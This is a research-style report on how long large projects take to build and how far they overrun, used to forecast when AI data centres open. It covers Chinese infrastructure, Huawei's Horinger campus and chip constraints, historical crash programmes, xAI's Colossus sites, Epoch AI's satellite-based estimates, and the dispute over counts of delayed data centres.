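Among the finished roads and railways, about 65% of 156 routes and road sections carried less traffic than forecast, with an average shortfall of 41%. The rest carried 61% more than forecast on average, and some were badly congested. The Yuanjiang–Mohei expressway cost 24% more than planned. Its traffic was 49% below forecast and its tolls were 53% lower, so its revenue was about a quarter of the forecast. Ansar and colleagues estimate that costs exceeded benefits for 55% of the 65 projects with enough data.

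Economists who favour heavy investment reply that a road that loses money can still be worthwhile for the wider network. Ansar and colleagues answer that planners had justified each project on its own, and that forecasters who get traffic wrong will be even worse at forecasting network benefits. This shows that the original business cases were poor, but the network benefits could still have been large.

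The paper's wider economic claims need more caution. It multiplies the 30.6% overrun by the $29.1 trillion that China invested between 2000 and 2014 to get $8.9 trillion of overruns. But 30.6% is a percentage of estimated cost, and $29.1 trillion is what China actually spent, so the correct result would be $6.8 trillion. Both figures are also extrapolated from 95 transport projects, worth about 0.2% of that investment, to all of it, including factories and apartment blocks. These problems don't affect the schedule results.

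### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Does the Chinese lead extend to AI campuses? Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, is building one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to measure the cooling units on the roofs, calculated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could draw. They estimated that four buildings with dense cooling could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks, a substation rated at 304 megawatts and backup generators rated at 230 megawatts.

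The images also show that Huawei began clearing land in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first operating AI building to June 2025, 20 months later, partly from the coloured smears that turning cooling fans leave in the images. Two more buildings were running by August 2026, and Epoch expects a fourth in December. Buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation.

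That is no faster than the American pace. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres in its database go from empty land to operation in under two years. One would expect this if practice matters more than nationality, because American companies have built many data centres and very few reactors. Horinger is only one campus, though, and Huawei had less reason to hurry if it was short of chips. The construction history also lacks planned opening dates, so it can't show whether Horinger is late.

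### Buildings without enough chips

Horinger had 170 megawatts of IT power in operation in November 2026. Cottier and Bye estimate that its chips could do as much work as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, an older chip used as a common unit, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 had about seven times as much power and 14 times as much compute, or almost twice as much compute per megawatt. The Chinese disadvantage is larger against Nvidia's newest chips. Xataka reports that a Chinese site would have only 40% of the compute of an American one with the same power.

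According to Epoch AI, Horinger had roughly the same capacity in August 2026 as the world's largest site had in August 2024. Faster construction would not have closed this gap. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, each with about 76% of the performance of an H100. A single campus with all of these chips would have had the compute of about 690,000 H100s, or about 60% of Colossus 2, and would have left none of the chips for other Chinese sites.

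*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026. American export controls limit Huawei's production by restricting its access to advanced chipmaking and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. The memory shortage should ease as Chinese memory production grows, but by then the lower performance of each Huawei chip will matter more. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei can't meet even domestic demand.

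The AI company DeepSeek faces this problem at a planned site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a report that the roughly one-gigawatt site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips for the site, but the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make, according to TechNode (2026).

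Another campus in Ulanqab shows how easily a construction forecast can exceed the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* projects that the campus's compute will grow from 123,000 to 388,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027. If the expansion used Huawei's 910C chips, it would need about 350,000, more than a third of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026. Newer chips would reduce the number, but the owner would have to compete for them with DeepSeek and Huawei's own campuses.

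China nevertheless has data centres with unused space. Epoch assumes that about 76% of the racks at Horinger are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. On that assumption, the four AI buildings will draw only about 216 of their 286 megawatts when all are open. A separate part of the campus has little cooling. One building there had no visible cooling equipment, and nothing changed there for at least six months.

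Chinese press reports in early 2025 gave much higher figures, claiming that up to 80% of newly built AI computing capacity stood idle. These figures are hard to check and predate the 2026 surge in demand. Data centres can stand idle even during a chip shortage, because a company that needs thousands of the latest chips in one place can't use centres with weaker chips or centres far from their customers. Investors and local governments built some of these quickly, and, as with the empty expressways, that didn't guarantee that anyone would use them. A state programme called "East Data, West Computing" steers data centres towards the cheap power of western provinces. China already had 633 hyperscale and large data centres in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

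### Using the Chinese record in a forecast

The Chinese results show that schedule overruns as long as those in the West are not inevitable. A project planned for 24 months would open after about 34 months with the average overrun in rich democracies, and after about 25 with the Chinese average. How China organised its projects probably explains much of the nine-month difference. But an American campus will be built under American institutions, so a forecaster should still start from American records and adjust only for advantages the site actually has.

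Established cloud companies already have some of these advantages, such as repeated designs and experienced contractors, which is probably why their building times match Horinger's. First-time developers have fewer, and no American company has the Chinese state's power over land, permits and the grid. If an American state gave data centres faster permits or grid connections, a forecaster could shorten that part of the schedule, but not the time for building halls or installing cooling, because neither change would speed up the construction work itself.

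Chinese building speed matters even less in a forecast of world compute. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites Epoch estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. Suppose new capacity is divided the same way and every site opens 12 months late. If the Chinese sites opened on time instead, the average delay would fall to 10.2 months. Even this overstates the benefit, because a Chinese building finished on time may have to wait for chips.

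The forecaster should therefore estimate Chinese compute from the supply of chips and memory, including any foreign chips that Chinese companies can buy, and use construction dates only to check that there is space for the chips. A delay at one Chinese campus would have little effect on total compute, because its owner or Huawei could usually send the chips to another site with empty racks.

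## Crash programmes and commercial urgency

The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years, and Apollo landed astronauts on the Moon in eight. If an urgent purpose and ample money let such projects avoid the usual overruns, AI campuses might avoid them too. The table compares the results of six crash programmes with their original targets. Costs are not adjusted for inflation.

| Programme | First target | First budget or estimate | Result | Final cost |
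|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A bomb in 1944 | Perhaps $500 million | First test in July 1945 | About $2 billion |
| Liberty ships | 6 million tons of merchant ships in 1942, soon raised to 8 million | $350 million for 200 ships | About 8 million tons in 1942 | About $2 million a ship |
| Apollo | A landing by the end of 1969 | About $20 billion | Landing in July 1969 | About $25 billion |
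| Operation Warp Speed | First Covid vaccine doses by January 2021 | Almost $10 billion | First doses in December 2020 | About $18 billion |
| Soviet N1 moon rocket | A landing in 1967 or 1968 | No reliable figure | Four failed launches, then cancellation | No reliable figure |
| US Synthetic Fuels Corporation | 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 | $20 billion at first, up to $88 billion later | Closed in 1986, far below target | A small part of the first $20 billion |

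### How the successful programmes bought time

The Manhattan Project finished at least six months late, a schedule overrun of about 20%. It cost about four times what James Conant, one of its scientific leaders, had guessed in May 1942. Much of the extra money went towards finishing sooner. Nobody knew the best way to make bomb fuel, so the managers built three kinds of uranium plant and several plutonium reactors at the same time. They started one uranium plant before anyone had made a satisfactory version of the filter it needed. When an unexpected reaction stalled the first large reactor in 1944, engineers could restart it because the builders had installed a third more fuel tubes than the physicists had asked for.

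The builders of the wartime Liberty cargo ships relied on repeating one simple design, which they adapted from a British one. They used an old type of steam engine because the navy needed the turbines. The government ordered ships in bulk and paid for new yards while the first ships were under construction. The time to build a ship fell from about eight months to about six weeks. The average ship cost roughly 14% more than the $1.75 million originally budgeted, before adjusting for inflation. Hurried welding and brittle steel left many hulls with cracks, and a few ships broke in two.

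Apollo met its deadline partly because the deadline had slack. NASA's planners had thought a landing possible in 1967. NASA's head, James Webb, had also roughly doubled his engineers' cost estimate before giving it to Congress. The programme overran Webb's figure by about 25% and the engineers' estimate by well over 100%. To save time, NASA tested all three stages of the Saturn V rocket together on its first flight instead of one by one. The hurry also contributed to a fire in 1967 that killed three astronauts and delayed crewed flights by more than a year.

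Apollo's total cost is uncertain. Hallan (2017) puts it at $98 billion, apparently in 2008 dollars, while The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* gives $290 billion in 2025 dollars for spending up to the first landing. Adjusting Hallan's figure to 2025 dollars for general inflation raises it only to about $150 billion, so the higher figure must include more programmes or use a price index that rises faster.

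Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, backed six vaccines based on three technologies. If each of n approaches independently has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three approaches at 50% each, that chance is 87.5%, at up to three times the cost of one approach. The government also paid factories to make doses before the trials had finished, and promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine. The first doses came early, but large quantities did not. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then.

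### The failures

The N1's designers also tried to save time and money by not building a stand to test-fire the whole first stage, which had 30 engines. All four launches failed between 1969 and 1972, and one wrecked the launch pad. The Soviet Union did not commit to a Moon landing until three years after the United States did. It also split its money between rival design bureaus, although backing two approaches only helps if there is enough money to finish at least one.

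Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to replace imported oil with fuel from coal and shale. The corporation could guarantee loans and prices, but the plants no longer made economic sense once oil became cheap. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* reports that observers generally consider the energy research of the 1970s less successful than the Manhattan and Apollo programmes. One likely reason is that the government was the only customer for a bomb or a moon landing, whereas synthetic fuel had to compete with oil. AI campuses also have to earn money in a market, so they share the risk that stopped the fuel plants and Intel's Ohio fab.

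The four successes among these six cases don't show how often crash programmes work, because the cases are famous. If 30% of crash programmes succeed, and people remember 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, then 63% of the programmes they remember will be successes.

### What a shorter schedule costs

Planners describe the price of speed by comparing a normal schedule with a "crash" schedule:

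Cost per month saved = (crash cost − normal cost) / (normal duration − crash duration)

Spending more to speed up a project brings its opening forward only if it shortens the slowest part. Suppose a campus needs 14 months for its halls, 16 for its chips and 24 for its grid connection. An owner who pays $200 million to finish the halls three months early saves no time, because the campus still has to wait for the grid connection. If the owner instead spends an extra $800 million on gas turbines that are ready in 15 months, the campus opens in month 16, when the chips arrive. That saves eight months at $100 million each. Opening another two months earlier would mean speeding up both the chips and the turbines, so each further month would probably cost more.

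Money can't shorten some delays. Warp Speed's trials had to wait for enough volunteers to catch Covid, and American regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose. A developer can't pay to shorten a legally fixed public comment period. It also can't buy next year's turbines from a factory that has already sold them all, unless another customer gives up its place.

It can also make sense to finish the cheaper parts of a project early so that the expensive parts don't sit idle. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the rest. If capital costs 10% a year, the servers and networking lose their value evenly over five years, and the rest does so over 20, then a month of idle servers and networking costs about $650 million per gigawatt. A month of idle buildings and power equipment costs about $150 million. The owner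 could therefore leave the buildings and power equipment idle for four months and still save money if that prevented one month of idle servers and networking. SpaceX is planning on this basis. According to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*, the company wants 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, well above what the chips it expects to have would need.

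### Colossus 1 and 2

The best commercial test of urgency is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought in 2026 and now calls SpaceXAI. According to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, xAI received quotes of 18 to 24 months for its first campus, Colossus 1, and moved into an empty appliance factory in Memphis instead. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first work to 24 April 2024 and estimates that 100,000 chips and 139 megawatts of IT power were running by 2 September, 131 days later. Musk's figure is 122 days. The better-known figure of 19 days covers only the time from setting up the hardware to the first training, according to HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years*.

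The factory came with only 15 megawatts of power, so xAI brought in mobile gas generators. *Colossus 1 & 2*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports that aerial photographs showed as many as 35 turbines there, though the permit was for 15. xAI removed many of them after the site got 300 megawatts from the grid. It also replaced the site's first cooling equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that the site's IT power fell temporarily from 340 to 268 megawatts in autumn 2025.

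Colossus 2 also started with an existing building, a warehouse in Memphis. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of its growth, most of them from *Colossus 2*.

| Date | Months since start | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 0 | 0 | – |
| October 2025 | 8 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 13 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 15 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Early November 2026 | 20 | 946 MW | not given |
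| February 2027 (projected in August 2026) | 24 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

These costs all come to about $38 billion per gigawatt, Epoch AI's standard figure, so they don't show how much xAI paid for speed. They would be the same even if xAI had paid twice the usual price for its cooling equipment.

xAI built the site very fast but still fell behind its plan. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that xAI planned to reach a gigawatt of facility power in 12 months, and forecast that it would do so in February 2026. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling, despite claims that the site had reached a gigawatt. A gigawatt of facility power corresponds to 714 megawatts of IT power, assuming a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.4. The site passed that level between early April and mid-June 2026, after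 13 to 15.5 months, a schedule overrun of 10% to 29%.

In May 2026, Colossus 2 had no grid power and ran on gas turbines at an old power plant site across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi regulators let portable turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. Gaffney (2026) reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that the site had 69 temporary turbines by July, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Neighbours describe a constant noise that keeps their children awake.

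The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that the turbines needed permits. xAI told the court that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them, and the Justice Department sided with the company. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, announced on 30 October that the court had refused to dismiss the case. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in November the state board upheld a separate permit for 41 permanent turbines.

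The disputes had not shut down the campus by then, but the company may only have postponed its power problem. It has agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The 41 permanent turbines total about 1,200 megawatts, which would support roughly 860 megawatts of IT power at a ratio of 1.4 megawatts of generating capacity per megawatt of IT power. The site already had about 946 megawatts of IT power in early November, so SpaceXAI will need more turbines or a grid connection just to keep what it has running. Cleanview lists an order for another 1,900 megawatts of large turbines, but they will also need permits and time to install.

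### What a month is worth

The rents SpaceX charges give a rough idea of why it is in such a hurry. *SpaceX*, by robonomics, quotes a company filing in which Google agrees to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 suggest this many chips need about 250 megawatts of IT power.

Google's price may be unusually high. For comparison, SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). Spread over the 1,286 megawatts that the two Colossus sites had in June, that is almost $2 million per megawatt each month. Some of the revenue came from other products, which raises this figure, but the capacity includes computers that the company used itself and earned no rent on, which lowers it. Cleanview's general estimate for AI data centres, as Gaffney reports it, is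 much lower, at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year, or about $0.8 million to $1 million each month.

The table applies each rate to a 250-megawatt block, on the assumption that the chips are already on site, customers rent all of them from the first day, and a late opening doesn't extend their working life. The assumed operating costs are $50 million a month, about half of which is for electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour.

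| Basis for revenue | Revenue per month | Value of opening a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Google's contract | $920 million | $870 million |
| SpaceX's AI revenue | $490 million | $440 million |
| Cleanview's estimate (midpoint) | $230 million | $180 million |

If the chips instead work for a fixed number of years after opening, starting a month early adds a month of revenue at the beginning but removes one at the end. If rents fall by 70% over that time, the net gain is 70% of the first month's revenue, or between $160 million and $640 million.

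The values in the table imply that the 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 in June were worth between $680 million and $3.3 billion a month. In early 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy about $2.9 billion of turbines. At the lowest value, that purchase pays for itself if it brings the opening forward by a little over four months. Utilities had told xAI that grid power would take years. The $2.9 billion excludes the turbines xAI rents but includes some for later expansion.

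The legal penalties are small by comparison. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). Even if a court applied that separately to each of the 27 turbines in the original complaint, the total would be about $100 million a month, far less than the cost of an order to switch the turbines off.

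These values depend on demand as well as speed. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could reach $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, but Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first few months of 2027.

### When everyone hurries

xAI saved some time without disadvantaging other builders. It used an empty factory, a warehouse and a disused power plant site, and it prepared the building, power and cooling at the same time. But Fortune (2024) reports that it also got a head start by using AI chips from Tesla's supply, which left fewer for Tesla. Cleanview calculates that xAI's 1,140 megawatts make up 67% of the order book of Solaris, a company that rents out turbines. That leaves about 560 megawatts for Solaris's other customers.

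Suppose four campuses each need a gigawatt of turbines, and the only factory makes a gigawatt every six months. The campuses get their turbines after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, or 15 on average. If the last owner in line pays to go first, it gets its turbines 18 months sooner and the other three each wait six months longer. The average stays at 15 months unless the higher price leads the factory to make turbines faster or the owners find another source of power.

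The wartime programmes had the same problem, and the government solved it by deciding which projects had to wait. The Manhattan Project got top priority for scarce materials and borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to replace copper in its magnets. In 1942 the government cancelled a large order for Liberty ships at a new yard in New Orleans because there wasn't enough steel. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American GDP in their peak years. Investment in AI data centres had already reached 1.4% by early 2026, but no official decides which campus goes first.

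A forecaster can therefore expect a shorter schedule from a builder that already has its turbines, chips and permits. Assuming the same schedule for all campuses would count the same turbines several times, unless manufacturers are expanding fast enough to supply every campus.

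## Build times of AI campuses seen from satellites and permits

Owners of AI campuses seldom publish their construction records, so researchers at Epoch AI use satellite images, permits and company statements to work out when work on each campus started, when it began operating and how much power it can draw. Their data show that a few companies have built campuses much faster than most power plants are built. The data can also be used to check five dates that Epoch projected in November 2025.

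### How Epoch AI dates and measures a campus

Epoch AI measures build times from when land clearing appears in satellite images. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days in clear weather and are sharp enough to show bare ground and new roofs. Counting cooling fans requires sharper commercial images, which are available only sporadically.

The analysts usually infer a campus's power from its cooling units, as they did at Horinger. They identify the type of unit, then count and measure its fans. They use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove.

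IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in the building's permit converts to about 212 megawatts. Where Epoch AI could compare the model with another reference, such as a chip count, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value.

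Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes much larger errors. Epoch's analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. The current estimate for the first building there is 369 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch relies on permits, chip data and press reports for them.

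Images of a roof can't show when the computers inside start work, so the analysts use their default of 150 days unless they have better evidence. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its operating dates to be accurate to within three months for the record-holding sites and six months for the others. A two-month delay at one campus is therefore hard to tell from an error in the estimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch's published method lacks detail on how to analyse the images, which makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce.

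### Build times, site by site

The table counts a gigawatt in facility power, as Epoch does in its own study of build times.

| Campus | Work began | First operation | Months to first operation | One gigawatt | Further months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | April to June 2026 | 6 to 8 |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | November 2026 (estimate) | 13 |
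| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | March 2026 | 9 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 | Not reached | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | Not reached | – |

Epoch AI (2025) concluded in a newsletter that build times for gigawatt-scale data centres "can be 2 years or less". Of these five, only Colossus 2 was built in that time, and xAI started with an existing warehouse. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, took about 25 months and Abilene about 29.

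Some of these dates rest partly on assumptions. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first seven buildings to June 2025 because their roofs had been complete for more than five months by then. The head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed in October that about 500,000 chips were running there, which is consistent with seven buildings.

The starting date can change the measured build time even more. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction at New Carlisle to September 2024 and reports that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch counts from the first land clearing in February 2024 and gets 16 months for the same seven buildings.

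Microsoft's two campuses took almost twice as long as Abilene and New Carlisle to begin operating, but they weren't necessarily late. The developer QTS unveiled the Fairwater Atlanta site in August 2022, according to *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). That was three months before ChatGPT came out, so QTS was probably planning a different kind of data centre. Counting from the unveiling instead of the land clearing would add eight months to the Atlanta build time.

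Most power plants take longer to build than any of these campuses. The average large dam takes 100 months and a Chinese reactor about 60 to 72. Small gas plants are an exception. Cleanview reports that Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, built a 360-megawatt gas plant there in 13 months. Crusoe used turbines derived from aircraft engines because lead times for larger, more efficient turbines had grown to as long as seven years, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

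Waits for grid connections in Northern Virginia rose from two years to as many as seven. A developer that applied on the day it cleared the land and faced a seven-year wait could have its first hall ready after 16 months, then wait more than five years for power. The campuses in the table look fast partly because their owners had found power elsewhere or arranged it earlier. At Abilene, a 200-megawatt substation from 2022 could supply the first two buildings. The build time there is counted from 2024, so it leaves out most of the work on that substation.

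### How fast the largest site is growing

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a 2.3-fold increase each year. In June, it reported that the record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. If both are right, computing capacity per megawatt at the record sites has risen by roughly 40% a year, because newer chips do more calculations with the same power.

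The seven-month figure comes from a line fitted to only ten record-setting points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates to reflect their margins of error, growth mostly ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, or a doubling time of five to ten months.

In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected capacity to return to the trend once a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana were finished. Hyperion would have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips in January 2028, compared with about 5 million on the trend line. If Hyperion opened seven months late, the trend line would have doubled and the campus would have less than 40% of the trend value. Expansions can make up some of the difference. By August, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would grow by more than 60% by early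 2027.

### Checking the projections of November 2025

In November 2025, Epoch AI named five campuses that would probably reach a gigawatt of facility power in 2026, the last of them in July. The table compares those projections with Epoch's November 2026 estimates. Facility power is 1.2 times IT power for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and 1.4 times for Colossus 2. For Abilene, it is eight times Epoch's estimate of 147 megawatts per building.

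| Campus | Projected date for one gigawatt | Date reached | IT power, November 2026 | Facility power, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April to June 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,744 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | Not reached | 636 MW | 763 MW |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | Not reached | 676 MW | 811 MW |
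| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimate) | 824 MW | 1,176 MW |

All five projections were too optimistic. New Carlisle was about two months late. Cleanview, using its own satellite analysis, also dates that campus's first gigawatt to March. Colossus 2 was two to four months late and Abilene about four. Prometheus was still short of a gigawatt six months after its projected date.

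Fairwater Atlanta missed for a different reason. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists 636 megawatts as both the current and final size, so the campus appears complete but smaller than Epoch had expected. Epoch had called it a borderline case from the start. A forecaster shouldn't count this error about size as a delay.

Part of the shortfall at Prometheus may also come from measurement. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the analysts removed five data centres and a tent building from their estimate of the campus, after an industry expert told them that the AI chips were elsewhere. In June they estimated its capacity as equivalent to 760,000 H100s. One version of their November ranking leaves Prometheus out of the top five, which puts it below 637,000. Meta is unlikely to have removed that many chips within months of installing them, so most of the drop probably comes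 from revisions to the estimate.

The same projections would look less accurate if checked against IT power. New Carlisle passed a gigawatt of IT power only in October 2026, and Colossus 2 only in November. Abilene's eight buildings will not reach that level.

If projections were equally likely to be too early or too late, and independent of one another, all five would be too optimistic one time in 32. The campuses compete for some of the same equipment, and one of the errors was about size, so the evidence of bias is weaker than that. But Epoch had no contract to win and was projecting from buildings that were already well advanced. In November 2025 it expected Abilene to need about eight more months, and the campus needed about 12. That four-month error is about as large in percentage terms as the 20-month error the owners of the Vogtle reactors made in 2017.

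Epoch AI's forecasts for Fairwater Wisconsin also slipped. Epoch expected the first phase in March 2026, and it reports that Microsoft announced the opening on 16 April. Its forecast for the whole campus has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

### Stargate Abilene

Abilene has the most detailed public record of these sites. Crusoe, which had never built a large data centre before, began putting up the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced a year later that the first phase was live. Cleanview calls this the fastest build it has measured. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts only one of the two buildings as fully operational by then, because images still showed trucks and construction equipment next to the other.

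| Buildings | Earlier date | Operational |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | Late September 2025 |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | 24 December 2025 (estimate) |
| 3 and 4 | March 2026 | Late May 2026 or later |
| 5 and 6 | None found | By 10 September 2026 |
| 7 and 8 | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimate) |

The earlier dates for Buildings 1 to 4 come from permits and other official filings, and the July date was Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch took Building 2's opening date from the filing that listed its planned completion, which is why the building appears to have opened exactly on time. Images from mid-January show it finished, so it can't have been very late.

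Buildings 3 and 4 at the OpenAI Stargate campus looked complete from above on 24 March 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, counted four buildings as operational. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 megawatts were operating, enough for only two buildings. Epoch then moved its date for buildings 3 and 4 from 1 April to late May, but Cleanview reported that they still weren't online in June. Crusoe had started building them in March 2025 and planned to finish in 12 months, so the schedule overrun was at least 17%.

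After the first buildings opened, problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. A database of opening dates would not include these outages.

Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that its customer had six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI compared Building 8 in March with Building 3 at a similar stage the previous September, and estimates that those two became operational around 1 November. The campus would then have taken 29 months from the first land clearing to the last building, rather than the roughly two years Epoch AI had expected.

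New Carlisle, which runs on grid power, reached a gigawatt about seven months before Abilene, although Amazon had started less than four months earlier. Abilene probably also cost more per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, while Cleanview gives $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical data centre without chips. Generating power on site may still have been faster in Abilene, since nobody knows how long a full grid connection would have taken there.

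OpenAI had also planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts, but it dropped the expansion in March 2026 and decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site with Crusoe. Those 900 megawatts therefore still count toward the world's planned capacity, though they are no longer part of OpenAI's plans for Abilene. In June, Epoch projected that the first part of Microsoft's site would be operating in September 2027.

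### Campuses missing from the data

Epoch AI looks for the largest campuses first, and those mostly serve the richest companies. On 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database includes a planned campus only if construction has started and completion looks likely, so the build times can't show how many announced campuses never reach that stage.

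An average of finished campuses also leaves out slow ones that are still unfinished. Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene took about 23 months on average to reach a gigawatt. Fairwater Wisconsin had gone 40 months without reaching one by November 2026, and including it would raise the average to at least 27 months.

A broader sample has some of the same problems. SynMax's *Data center construction trends 2025 2027* covers 138 American projects totaling nine gigawatts and finds that large campuses often go up as fast as small ones. The projects averaged only about 65 megawatts, so the result may not hold for a campus 15 or 30 times that size. Large campuses made up 94% of the sample, which leaves few small ones for comparison. Since SynMax compares its sample with the capacity added in 2025, it presumably left out projects that should have opened that year and didn't.

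A campus can be built quickly and still miss its target date. Colossus 2 was the fastest of the five campuses but missed xAI's 12-month target, while the first building at Fairwater Wisconsin took 33 months and opened within weeks of Epoch's forecast. Build times are more useful for judging whether a promised date is possible. A developer that clears land in January 2027 and promises a gigawatt by that December would have to build faster than xAI did at Colossus 2, where a warehouse was already standing.

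## Counts of delayed data centres and the dispute over them

In 2026 several firms tried to estimate how much announced capacity would open on time, a figure that Epoch AI's database can't provide. By April, news outlets were reporting that half of the US data centres planned for that year would be late or cancelled. In June SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, replied that its own forecast for the end of the year had barely changed.

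### Who counted what

The best-known estimate comes from Wang's *Data center outlook* (2026), written for Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy projects to utilities, developers and investors. SynMax, which sells satellite analysis to energy traders and financial institutions, gave its own estimate to the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware repeats SynMax's figure in *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

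Ansar, Lezak and Wolf (2026) wrote *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* for Oxford University's Smith School and Marex, a commodity broker that employs Wolf and funds the research programme. Atif Ansar, who also led the study of Chinese roads and railways, co-founded Foresight, which sells scheduling software to data centre builders. He gave Foresight's figures in Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom*. Bernstein, whose estimate Hindustan Times reports, sells investment research.

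| Who counted | What they counted | Meaning of "delayed" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, for Sightline Climate | Capacity due in 2026 at data centres above 50 MW, worldwide | Not open by the end of 2026 | 30–50% likely to be late |
| SynMax, relayed by Tom's Hardware | US AI data centre sites due in 2026 | More than three months behind the projected date | About 40% |
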